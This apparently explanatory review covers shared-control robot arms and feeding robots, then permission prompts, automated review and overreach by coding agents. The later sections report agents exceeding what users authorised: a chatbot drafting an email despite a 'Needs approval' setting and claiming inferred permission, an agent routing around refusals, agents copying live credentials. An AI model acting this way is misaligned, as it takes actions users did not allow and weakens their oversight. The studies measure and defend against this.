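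Herlant and colleagues then timed six able-bodied volunteers who used a similar arm to dial 911, pour water and unscrew a jar. The volunteers spent 17% of their time switching modes and made more than 100 switches each, on average, without getting noticeably quicker at it. A mode switch is an explicit signal, but it only determines how the robot interprets the next push of the joystick.

The researchers tested automatic mode switching in a simple simulation, where people steered a dot around obstacles, horizontally in one mode and vertically in the other. In an earlier test, people had been in the quickest mode for reaching the goal between 73% and 93% of the time, depending on the layout, so the program switched to that mode automatically. This startled many of the 13 able-bodied participants at first, but all except two soon came to strongly prefer it. They were no faster with automatic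 switching than when they switched modes themselves.

In one version, users could switch back and stay in their chosen mode. In another, the program switched back to the mode it had selected after every move. People liked the two versions about equally, probably because they rarely disagreed with the program's selection. But the program already had their destination, which a real robot arm would also have to infer.

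### Helping before the goal is clear

Blending, in which the robot's share of control grows with its confidence, gives little help until the robot is fairly sure of the goal. *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) presents a method that can help sooner. The robot works out the best movement for each possible goal, weights each movement by the probability of that goal, and adds the results.

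In the earlier example, the two cups were 40 cm forward, one 30 cm to the left and the other 30 cm to the right. The best movement toward either cup goes forward by 80% of its length and sideways by 60%. If the cups are equally likely, the sideways parts cancel out and the robot moves straight forward, which is useful whichever cup the person wants. If the gripper were directly between the cups, the two movements would cancel out completely and the robot would wait for the person to steer.

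Javdani and colleagues first compared this method with blending in a grasping task. Ten people, all with experience in robotics, used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were faster with the new method and moved the joysticks less, but felt less in control. They averaged 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer the new method), although with so few people this lean towards blending could be chance. One disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own". People who preferred the new method sometimes let the robot do most of the work and only nudged it towards the right object, while those who preferred blending often pushed against the robot.

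The second experiment was harder. Able-bodied volunteers used a joystick with three modes to position a fork above one of three bites of food. The researchers analysed 22 people's results with four methods:

| Method | What the robot does | Speed | Feeling of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct control | Follows the joystick | Slowest, with blending | Highest |
| Blending | Helps once it is confident of the goal | No faster than direct control | Second |
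| New method | Helps towards all likely goals from the start | Second | Third |
| Full autonomy | Chooses a bite and positions the fork | Fastest | Lowest |

This time, people preferred the new method to blending. They also speared the food they wanted more often with it than with blending or direct control, and eight of them never had to switch modes. Blending did badly because 69% of the time the robot's confidence was too low for it to help. The hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards, came at the start, so people had to do it themselves.

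On average, people ranked direct control above full autonomy, though again this could be chance. Under full autonomy, the robot chose a bite without regard to which one the person wanted. One user complained that it "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted". This is a good reason to let people choose their food, but it gives little evidence about how they would feel about a robot that tries to infer their choice.

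With the new method, when the camera's estimate of the food's position was slightly off, the robot kept pulling the fork back to the wrong place while the person tried to correct it. A robot that starts helping early can also interfere early, for example if the person wants something that is not on its list of goals.

### What disabled users preferred

None of the volunteers in these experiments needed a robot arm, but Kim, Hazlett and colleagues (2010) studied ten people with spinal cord injuries in *On the Relationship between Autonomy, Performance, and Satisfaction*. The participants practised fetching six objects from two shelves in weekly sessions over three weeks. The researchers randomly divided them into two groups. One group steered the gripper manually, while the other clicked on an object in a camera image and the arm fetched it.

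People in the automatic group needed fewer commands. The 2010 report also describes them as faster, but *How Autonomy Impacts Performance and Satisfaction* (Kim, Knudsen and colleagues, 2012) reports that the two groups took similar times by the end of the study. The manual group had improved greatly with practice, which may explain why the two reports differ.

The manual group rated the device's effect on their lives at 2.19 on average, and the automatic group at 2.00, on a scale from −3 to 3. If each group had five people, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.32, so chance could easily produce a gap of 0.19. Kim and colleagues conclude that the manual group was more satisfied, and participants said in interviews that they liked being in charge, but the safer conclusion is that automation saved effort without making people noticeably happier with the robot.

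The study also did not test goal inference, because people in the automatic group selected the object with a click. It compared one explicit signal about the goal with many explicit signals about how to reach it.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested smaller differences in how much a robot decided. Ten people with mobility impairments ate fruit from the robot's fork in a laboratory. In one version, users decided how the robot should pick up the food, how it should bring the food to their mouth, and when. In each of three other versions, the robot took over one of these decisions. The researchers found no significant difference in preference between the versions, either in the laboratory or among another eight disabled people who watched videos of the robot.

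"No significant difference" is weak evidence that people don't care, because a study of ten people would usually miss even a fairly strong preference. Suppose 70% of all potential users would choose the more automatic version. At least nine of the ten participants would have to choose it for a standard two-sided test to count the result as significant, and the chance of that is only 15%.

In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' small sample, the six people with more severe impairments gave the versions higher scores for control, effort and willingness to use them than the four with milder impairments did. One of the six wanted to give a single command and have the robot decide everything except its speed.

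If users differ this much, designers could let them set the level of help themselves. Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016), in *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, tried this with 17 people, four of whom had spinal cord injuries. All of them settled on a level.

### Choosing the moment for a bite

A feeding robot also has to decide when to bring the fork to someone's mouth. A fork that comes too early may interrupt a conversation or arrive while the person is still chewing, and one that comes too late keeps them waiting while they're hungry.

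Ondras, Anwar and colleagues (2022), in *Human-Robot Commensality*, compared three ways for a robot to decide when to offer a bite, using ten groups of three people without mobility impairments. In each group, the robot fed one person, whom the researchers had asked to keep their upper body still. It offered a bite after a fixed 44.5 seconds, when the person opened their mouth, or when a model predicted that they wanted one. The researchers had trained the model on recordings of 90 people eating in groups of three. It used the time since the person's last bite, the number of bites they had eaten, and what the two other diners were doing, such as where they were looking and whether they were talking.

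Both the users and their companions tended to prefer the model to the other methods. This is surprising, because the model scored only 0.66 on the recordings, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may have preferred it partly because the alternatives were poor. They found the fixed interval rather slow. In the open-mouth version, the robot said "When ready, look at me and open your mouth" before every bite, and seven of the ten users complained that the voice was distracting.

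The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of asking for a signal from the effect of a talking robot. When people rated each method on its own, their ratings of the model and the open mouth did not differ significantly. One user also missed being able to signal for food.

*WAFFLE* (Padmanabha, Jenamani and colleagues, 2025) uses sensors worn by the user to time a feeding robot's movements. A motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone against the throat detect head movements, chewing and talking, and a model uses these signals to predict how many seconds remain until the next bite. The robot moves forward when the prediction is at or below a threshold, such as six seconds, and stops when it is above. Users can adjust the threshold to make the robot more or less assertive.

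To train the model, the researchers had six volunteers hold down a button to bring the fork closer and release it to stop. For eight others, a researcher secretly worked the button while watching for the cues caregivers use. The system therefore learned to infer intent partly from explicit signals, but its users do not have to give such signals.

Fifteen people without impairments compared it with an open-mouth trigger and a fixed interval. Most preferred the sensors, both when eating alone and in company. They also felt at least as much in control as with the other methods, which contradicts the pattern in Javdani and colleagues' experiments. This may be because the robot reacts continuously. If it starts too early, the person can go on chewing or talking and the fork should stop, so a wrong guess does little harm. Two people with motor impairments also tried the system at home, with good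 results, but two people are too few to show how well it works for disabled users in general.

### The Midas touch

Many people who cannot use their hands can still control their eyes, so gaze seems a natural way to direct a robot. But people also use their eyes to see. If a robot arm treats every look as a command, it may reach for a cup when the user only glanced to check whether it was full. Robert Jacob, a computer scientist who studied eye-controlled screens, described this in 1991 as the Midas touch problem, after the king who turned everything he touched to gold.

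The usual remedy is a dwell time: a look counts as a choice only if it lasts long enough. Suppose someone looks at four other items on a menu before finding the right one. If the dwell time is so short that each look has a 20% chance of selecting the item by accident, the chance of at least one mistake is 59%. A longer dwell time that cuts the chance per look to 2% lowers that chance to 8%, but the person then has to look longer at every item they want.

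Jacob found that dwell times of about a fifth of a second worked well when a wrong choice was easy to undo. Very long dwell times were less useful, because people do not naturally stare at one spot for that long and may think the system has crashed. For choices that are harder to undo, a designer can add a click to confirm the object the user is looking at. This removes most of the ambiguity, but the user must be able to make another reliable movement, such as pressing a switch with their head.

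Feeding robots that respond to an open mouth have the same problem, because people open their mouths to talk as well as to eat. Researchers disagree on whether an open mouth is a signal. Ondras and colleagues describe it as giving the user explicit control, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues count it as automatic timing. Ondras and colleagues also asked the user to look at the robot, which makes an accidental trigger less likely but interrupts the conversation.

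A robot could also use gaze as evidence without treating it as a command. If someone is already steering towards two cups and keeps looking at the blue one, the robot can raise its estimate of the probability that they want it. A stray glance then changes that estimate slightly but doesn't start the arm moving.

### Ten meals at home

*Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System* (Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues, 2025) describes a feeding robot that by default waits for the user's input before each new stage, such as approaching the mouth. Users can change a setting to let it continue automatically. They can also pause it at any time, choose what it should do next, or steer it themselves.

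Five people with motor impairments and a man with quadriplegia who had helped develop the robot each used it to eat a meal in an office, conference room or cafeteria. Their median times per bite ranged from one minute to almost two and a half minutes, compared with 18 to 30 seconds for people without disabilities. Even so, all but one of the six reported less mental effort than is typical in studies that use the same questionnaire, and as a group they rated the robot above caregivers for control and independence.

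Touchscreen users could give commands while chewing or talking, but people who used their voice or a mouth-operated joystick could not.

The man who had helped to develop the robot then used it for ten meals at home over five days. In four of the meals, the robot brought fewer than 80% of the bites to his mouth without his help. In some lighting it could not reliably locate his face, and he did not want a fork coming towards his eyes. He therefore adjusted the arm's resting position so that he could press one button to turn a single joint and bring the fork straight to his mouth. This workaround, which neither he nor the researchers had planned, replaced a complicated manual task with a simple explicit signal.

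He called eating this way "weirdly empowering", even if a meal took him three times as long. He had hoped to work while he ate, but the robot needed too much of his attention. He is a co-author of the study, and the researchers were there at every meal to set up the robot and monitor its software. The study shows that a robot with many explicit controls can be worth using. It did not compare this robot with one that waited for him less often, so it doesn't show whether he would have liked that less.

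### Who took part

Most direct comparisons come from small groups of people without disabilities. According to *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026), research on feeding robots has concentrated on technical improvements and laboratory tests. Volunteers can eat normally after an experiment, even if researchers make them sit still during it. Someone who depends on the robot may tire sooner and put up with more mistakes. They will also get far more practice than the five minutes Javdani and colleagues gave people before the feeding experiment.

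Practice could change the results in either direction, and nobody in these studies used two competing methods for months. The manual group in the three-week study became much faster, which favours explicit control. But some people in Javdani and colleagues' grasping task said they might come to like the more active robot once they understood it, which favours inference.

Larger studies with disabled people are possible. Goldau, Pascher and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Control in Assistive Application*, recruited 24 people with limited use of their arms to test shared control, although they split 81 trials among three input devices. Studies at home tend to be much smaller. *Beyond Cybathlon* (2026) describes one in which a single operator used a robot for everyday tasks, some by remote control alone and others with help from a system that automatically moved the robot into position. Because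 the two kinds of control were used for different tasks, the results cannot show which was better.

### Why people sometimes prefer the slower robot

Poor guesses by the robot explain some of the preference for explicit control. The man who ate at home took over when the robot could not locate his face. In the study of people with spinal cord injuries, users who needed more clicks were less satisfied, and this correlation was much stronger in the automatic group (−0.9) than in the manual group (−0.3). People may forgive a machine's failures less readily than their own, though in groups this small one unhappy user can change a correlation a lot. Poor guesses don't explain all of the preference, because in the grasping task people felt less in control even though the robot's help made them faster and they noticed the improvement.

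The burden of signalling seems to matter at least as much. People with two joysticks and an easy task leaned towards the method that left more to them, while people with one joystick, three modes and a harder task preferred the method that did more. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including their participants, but Bhattacharjee and colleagues' results fit the same explanation, since people with more severe impairments, who usually find signalling harder, were more positive. The burden also depends on the setting. The ten people in that study preferred to give commands by voice when they ate alone and through a screen when they ate with someone else, because speaking to the robot could interrupt the conversation.

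People may also dislike help they cannot predict. Javdani and colleagues did not explain the methods to their participants, and one participant complained of unexpected movements. The participants who were startled by automatic mode switching soon learned when to expect it and began to steer in ways that took advantage of it. If surprise is the main problem, showing users the robot's prediction, as Dragan and Srinivasa suggest, should help. None of these experiments tested that separately, so it remains a plausible guess.

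Finally, some people want to be in charge, but not of everything. The man who ate at home wanted to control how the fork approached his face. When the researchers suggested he could also customise the robot's map of nearby obstacles, he told them to automate it completely. Other users wanted to choose their food or the robot's speed, and showed little interest in the angle of its wrist. This would explain why people disliked a robot that chose their marshmallow but liked one that turned the fork for them.

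To separate these explanations, researchers would need to hold the robot's accuracy constant while varying how hard it is for the user to signal and whether the robot shows its guess. One participant in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study suggested that the robot work automatically until something goes wrong, such as failing to pick up a piece of food, and then ask how to proceed.

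## Do approval prompts record what users want?

Coding agents commonly show a permission prompt before they run a command or change a file, and the user clicks to allow or deny that one action. The click is excellent evidence of what the user wants if they thought about the action, but the agent can't distinguish it from a click made just to dismiss the prompt, which is hardly evidence at all.

### Prompts, standing rules and automated review

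There are two main alternatives to asking about every action. The user can set a standing rule, such as "never delete anything", or a second model can review each action in the user's place.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) surveys 21 proposals for letting users control what agents may do, and tries out five commercial agents. It sorts the designs by how users state a policy, how the system turns that policy into working rules, and how the system enforces those rules.

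Users may state a policy in ordinary language, pick from fixed options such as "always", "once" and "never", or fill in structured rules. Five of the proposals instead have a model predict the policy from the task. To derive its rules, a system can take the user's choice exactly as given, translate it by a fixed procedure, or have a model interpret it. Interpretation saves the user effort, but the system is then again inferring what the user wants. If someone types "send my passport details only to airlines", for example, a model may have to decide whether a travel agency selling airline tickets counts. To enforce the rules, ordinary software can check each action, a second model can judge it, or the user can decide on the spot, as with a permission prompt.

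Michael and Roesner found three recurring aims in the proposals: little effort for the user, precisely defined rules, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgment. No proposal achieved all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later, so in the others a permission could stay in effect after the user no longer wanted it.

The commercial agents that Michael and Roesner tested in May and June 2026 tended towards extremes. ChatGPT's chat mode required approval for every action that needed a permission, and the researchers found no way to approve anything in advance. Its agent mode, which operated a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser. The Claude chatbot had a "Needs approval" setting, but Claude created an email draft without asking while that setting was on. When the researchers asked why, Claude claimed to have inferred permission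 from their request. A draft is harmless, but a user who chose that setting had asked Claude to wait for explicit approval, and Claude sometimes relied on inference instead. These products change quickly, so the details may already be different.

### One dangerous command per session

Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). This doesn't prove that users are careless, because a perfectly careful user would also approve 97% of the prompts if 97% of the proposed commands were fine. Testing whether users notice bad commands requires deliberately inserting some.

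Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, though approving it ran nothing dangerous. The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6%). Automated review blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

Automated review missed 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share caught from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers also became less likely to refuse dangerous commands as sessions went on, refusing about 17% early on but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts.

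The testers worked in an unfamiliar environment set up for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Some may have reasonably assumed that nothing there could do harm, and would have been more careful on their own computers. The fall from 17% to 5% is also hard to interpret, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. Unless Anthropic placed the dangerous command at random, some of the decline could reflect which testers were seeing the command at that point.

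Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it used the results to justify making automated review the default. It did not report how often automated review blocked safe commands in this study, which matters because a reviewer that blocked every command would have blocked all the dangerous ones. The developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people asked to click "OK" every few steps will not keep an agent safe, but he points out that automated review still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about prompt injection.

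Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. However, users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier jobs.

### When users write the rules

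*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) compared all three ways of giving permission in a more everyday setting. The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Eleven were needed to do what the user had asked, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass.

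One group approved or denied every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and asked the participant to decide on the other ten. The last group set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

| How users gave permission | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Total time, including writing rules |
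|---|---|---|---|
| Approving every action | 18 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 10 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Own standing rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between this group and the per-action approval group remained statistically reliable, but the difference from the automated review group did not. The automated review result is weak evidence about the model's ability to stop overreach, because the model could only allow an action or refer it to the user. It referred all seven overreach actions, so people made every decision to block them.

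Standing rules did badly mainly because participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent those decisions back to a prompt. They then approved 67% of the overreach they were asked about, compared with 40% in the group that was prompted for every action. This could be partly because people with strong objections had chosen "never" and so did not see those prompts. But that can't explain why they blocked less overall, since the 39.6% they blocked includes everything their "never" rules stopped. Perhaps having written rules made people feel protected, though the experiment did not test this.

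Every attempt to access private information in the simulated day was overreach, so a "never" rule would not have blocked any legitimate access. Only ten of the 35 participants chose that rule. Participants could not know in advance that every attempt would be overreach, and "ask" must have looked like the cautious choice.

Yan also asked everyone beforehand what they would want in similar situations. In 56 cases, someone in the standing-rules group said the assistant should never do something, left it on "ask", and then received a prompt about it. They approved it in 24 of those cases. They may have changed their minds when they saw the details, or not thought about it much. If people's answers can change within about ten minutes, some of them probably had no settled preference for the prompt to record.

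Users sometimes welcome overreach. Of the 34 people who were asked to approve every action, 30 let the assistant call the airport to confirm their flight, though nobody had asked it to. Excluding that call, this group blocked 68% of the overreach. A user who approves a helpful extra has authorised it, so the prompt has worked as intended.

### Why approval did better in Yan's experiment

In Yan's experiment, people who had to approve or reject every action blocked about 60% of overreach, but Anthropic's testers blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands. The most likely reason is that bad actions were much more common in Yan's experiment. Seven of its 18 actions were overreach, so participants soon had reason to be suspicious, while Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command among what could be dozens of routine ones.

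Yan's participants also had no other task. Yan told them that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", and the average session lasted about 11 minutes. Anthropic's testers were trying to complete coding work, which the prompts interrupted. Finally, Yan described each action in plain language, such as "Read your private messages", which is easier to judge than a shell command, even for a programmer.

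Wauters (2026), in *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands*, analysed 409,000 decisions from a browser game about approving a coding agent's commands. Players knew they were being tested. About 34% of the commands were threats, and the average player caught two-thirds of them. The commands were technical and the players were under time pressure, so plain language can't be essential to catching that many. Frequent threats and knowing what to look for seem to matter more, although people who choose to play such a game may know more about security than most.

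In real work, bad commands are rare and come without warning, so Anthropic's figure is probably the better guide to what developers catch in practice, even if its artificial setting makes it somewhat too low.

### What practitioners say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners who use AI agents and surveyed another 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. About 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

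In the survey, 77% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This is a sensible strategy, but Anthropic's testers approved most of the commands that should have prompted a closer check. Respondents also said they were more willing to grant permission in a controlled environment, which supports the suspicion that the test setting made Anthropic's testers more lenient.

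Users can also be confident in an agent's work without having checked it. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes made mistakes. Participants readily noticed mistakes that caused a visible failure, but they often missed those that passed the available checks and remained highly confident. In earlier interviews, users described approving actions and asking for fixes without thinking about what the agent was doing.

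Security researchers had noticed similar behaviour long before AI agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 field experiment in which people more or less automatically accepted consent dialogs that resembled familiar ones, and a 2012 study in which few Android users paid attention to or understood the permissions that apps requested. Psychologists call this habituation, meaning that people respond less to something the more often they see it. A 2013 study of browser warnings found that their effectiveness depended strongly on their design, so habituation is not a reason to abandon prompts altogether.

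Habituation also makes it risky to learn a user's preferences from their clicks. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect tiredness or time pressure. A system that learned from those approvals to stop asking might then take actions the user didn't want.

### Approvals with limits

Users who tire of prompts often grant far more permission than they need to. Anthropic found that about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules allowing shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can do almost anything.

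*Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra et al., 2026) presents ConLeash, a system designed to make lasting approvals narrower. ConLeash describes each action by what it reads, where the results go, how sensitive the data is, and what the action changes. When an agent first asks to search for pricing data, for example, the user can allow searches of the current file only or of the whole sales folder. Later searches inside the chosen area go ahead without a prompt. If the agent then tries to search the user's home directory, ConLeash asks again, whereas an ordinary "always allow" for the search tool would have permitted that search.

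In a trial with 16 people, 13 said beforehand that they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts. Participants chose a lasting approval in 46% of their decisions with ConLeash, compared with 13% when the only lasting approval covered an entire tool. Earlier approvals covered 42% of actions, so ConLeash let those through without asking. Of the 16 participants, 15 preferred ConLeash.

These participants were much more willing to settle decisions in advance than Yan's, who did so in only 19% of their rules. The tasks differed, but the timing and scope of the choices may explain some of the gap. Yan's participants had to write one rule for everything that involved spending money before they had seen any purchases, whereas ConLeash's users chose a limit for a specific request as it came up.

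ConLeash's designers ran the trial themselves, and it was small. It showed that people like bounded approvals and use them, but it didn't show that they refuse harmful actions when the system asks again. Someone who clicks "always allow" to dismiss a prompt may do the same with a narrower version. The limit then reduces the damage, but the click is no better evidence of what the user wants. ConLeash also uses a language model to describe each action, so it can misjudge whether an action falls within the limit.

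### What a click is evidence of

An approval is informative only if people approve actions they want more often than actions they don't. Anthropic's testers approved 86.4% of the dangerous commands. Even if they approved every safe command, they were only 1.16 times as likely to approve a safe command as a dangerous one. If the probability that a user wanted an action was 90% before the prompt, an approval would raise it to about 91%. After 50 prompts, the ratio falls to 1.05, and an approval barely changes that probability. It mostly shows that the user wants the agent to continue the task, which was already clear.

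Better prompts can make a user's click more informative. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Several steps later, the agent asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient and file name look fine, but the agent has built the file from the raw invoices that the user wanted to keep private.

The researchers had 80 volunteers each decide whether to approve 12 requests like this, half of them unsafe. Each person saw one of four kinds of prompt. The first gave a short description of the action, and the second added its exact details. The third also showed the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. The fourth connected the same facts as the third to state the action's consequence, for example that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor.

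| What the prompt showed | Legitimate requests approved | Unsafe requests approved | Ratio | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 91.7% | 55.0% | 1.7 | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 90.0% | 43.3% | 2.1 | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 87.5% | 32.5% | 2.7 | 39 seconds |
| Described consequence | 85.8% | 24.2% | 3.6 | 33 seconds |

If an agent is already 90% sure that the user wants an action, a yes to the short description raises that probability to about 94%, and a yes to the described consequence raises it to 97%.

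Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. Describing the consequence did better than the log by an adjusted 7.9 percentage points, but this further gain is uncertain because the 95% interval ran from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. It did no better than the log when the danger depended on a chain of several steps. Half the requests were unsafe, so the participants were probably more alert than people are at work.

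Still, ordinary prompts could be much better. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents harming files, identified 31 cases in which the prompt did not tell users enough to make an informed decision. In one case, the agent asked to run "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the script contains. Salerno and colleagues suggest that prompts also show whether the user can undo the action.

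The description has to come from a reliable source. Hossain and colleagues base theirs on a record of what the agent did rather than on the agent's own account. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attacks designed to tire reviewers out or mislead them with harmless-looking summaries.

Careful prompts also take time. At 33 seconds each, 200 prompts a day would take nearly two hours, and 20 would take 11 minutes. Describing consequences in each prompt is therefore practical only if designers make prompts less frequent, for instance by letting the agent read project files freely and using bounded approvals for repeated actions.

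Asking less often is unlikely to be enough by itself. Even early in their sessions, Anthropic's testers caught only about 17% of the dangerous commands. In Yan's experiment, people who saw ten prompts blocked no more overreach than those who saw 18. Better timing can at least make the prompts less of a burden. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), an experiment with 48 people, tasks took 13.5% less time when participants confirmed the agent's work at chosen points along the way instead of only at the end, and 81% preferred confirming along the way.

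Designers can also ask users to approve a plan before work begins. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them, compared with 3% of its permission requests. They evidently give plans more thought, perhaps because a plan is closer to how they think about the task and is easy to change at that stage. The figure doesn't show whether they reject the right plans, and nobody seems to have repeated Anthropic's experiment using a dangerous plan to find out.

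A plan also leaves out details. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) notes that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a single step. A user might approve "remove temporary files" without knowing that the agent counts an old backup as temporary. Approval of a plan is good evidence that the user wants its goal and accepts its general method, but an agent should still ask before a step that is hard to undo or that the plan did not clearly include.

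An agent can learn more from a refusal than from an approval. With each of Hossain and colleagues' four prompts, people refused unsafe requests more than five times as often as legitimate ones. Refusing interrupts the work, so people seldom do it without a reason.

The scope of a refusal is less clear. One practitioner interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had denied several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, while fixing a bug. Codex eventually stopped asking and carried on another way, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits they had tried to set. Someone who refuses to let an agent open a password file may be happy for it to finish the job without the password, or may not want it to do anything that needs the password. A prompt that offered both answers would let the user choose between them.

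## Can AI agents judge what a user has authorised?

Since people approve most of the dangerous commands they see in approval prompts, some developers now let AI models decide whether an action is authorised. The agent can judge whether the user's request covers the action, or a second model can review the action before it happens. Researchers have tested both arrangements, mainly on coding agents. The models do much better when someone has written down what is permitted than when they have to infer it from a vague request.

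### When the agent decides for itself

Qu and colleagues, who gave the example of the folder with the credentials file, built 500 harmless tasks that an agent could finish without exceeding its authority. They count an action as overreach if the request did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changed something or read a sensitive file. They ran four coding products about 7,500 times in total, with approval checks switched off so that only the agent's own judgement could prevent overreach. The table shows how often each product overreached with the three models they tested in all four.

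| Product | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

Sonnet 4.6 overreached in 1.1% of runs in one product and 27.7% in another. Each product adds its own instructions, tools and rules about when to pause, and Qu and colleagues say OpenHands' rates are low because it asks before continuing. The rates are probably a little too high. A person who rechecked 50 of the runs found that the automatic scoring had missed no overreach, but that about a quarter of the runs it had flagged were fine.

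For a smaller set of 76 tasks, the researchers wrote each request in two versions that differed only in whether they included a paragraph stating what the agent was allowed to do. In Claude Code with GLM-4.6, the agent never overreached when the paragraph was included, but overreached in 17.1% of runs when it was left out. Leaving it out also raised the rate from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7 and from 3.9% to 15.8% with Sonnet 4.6.

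These agents could evidently respect a limit they were told about, but they were much worse at inferring the same limit from the task. The size of the effect is uncertain because the researchers chose the 76 tasks by hand. When they also varied the wording, the files and other features at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6.

A user can take advantage of this by stating the scope in the request, but that only helps with things the user thinks of. An agent can also exceed a written limit. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) distinguishes instructions, which only advise the agent, from permission rules and sandboxes, which the software enforces.

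The result also matters for testing agents. A test that states in every task what the agent is allowed to do measures whether the agent follows instructions. It will make the agent look safer than it is with ordinary users, who rarely state those limits.

### Looking harder for overreach

Several of the same researchers then built a tool that searches for overreach. In *SNARE*, Qu, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran four products with five models on harmless tasks, 10,000 times in total, and found overreach in 19.51% of runs. In one task, a user asked for help moving an old database to a new layout. All four products opened a file of live credentials and copied the credentials into files on disk, although they could have referred to them by name.

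Qu and colleagues describe the one-in-five figure as a measure of how often they could elicit overreach, not of how common it is in everyday requests. The tool gave extra runs to the kinds of task that had already caused trouble, and added text or files that nudged the agent towards overstepping. It also counted any unrequested new or missing file as overreach, even if the user would have been happy with it.

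The ranking of products changed completely. OpenHands with Sonnet 4.6 went from 1.1% in the earlier test to 42.8%, the highest rate of any product using that model, while Claude Code fell from 27.7% to 19.6%. The stricter rule about files may explain some of this, since a product that leaves working files behind would now score badly, but the tests differ in too many other ways to be sure. Neither test is a good basis for choosing a product, and by July 2026 Anthropic had also released a successor to Sonnet 4.6.

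In both tests, however, the software around a model affected the results more than the model did. In the larger test, the choice of software accounted for 56% of the variation in overreach rates, the choice of model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. GLM-5, for example, overreached in 8% of runs in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands. Certifying that a model respects its users' limits therefore makes little sense without naming the software it will run in.

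### Training agents to hold back

Developers can also train a model to use no more authority than a task needs. In *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, Tu and Tu (2026) set a limit for each of 1,500 practice tasks, such as reading one file but writing none. They trained a small model by rewarding it for finishing the task and penalising it for exceeding the limit. On 500 new tasks, overreach fell from 4.56% of attempts to 0.79%.

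The trained model also completed more tasks, so it did not achieve this by refusing to work. Both models had the same written instructions to use as little authority as possible, so the training added something that the instructions alone did not. However, the tasks were synthetic, and Tu and Tu reported the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run finished safely 98% of the time and the other two 86%. Tu and Tu conclude that trained restraint should supplement permission checks, not replace them.

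An agent may also start within its limits but later lose track of them. OpenAI found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and that training them to remember kept them aligned for longer.

### How auto mode reviews an action

Claude Code's auto mode uses a second model to review the agent's actions before they are carried out. In Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers, this automated review caught most of the dangerous commands. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the design as of March 2026.

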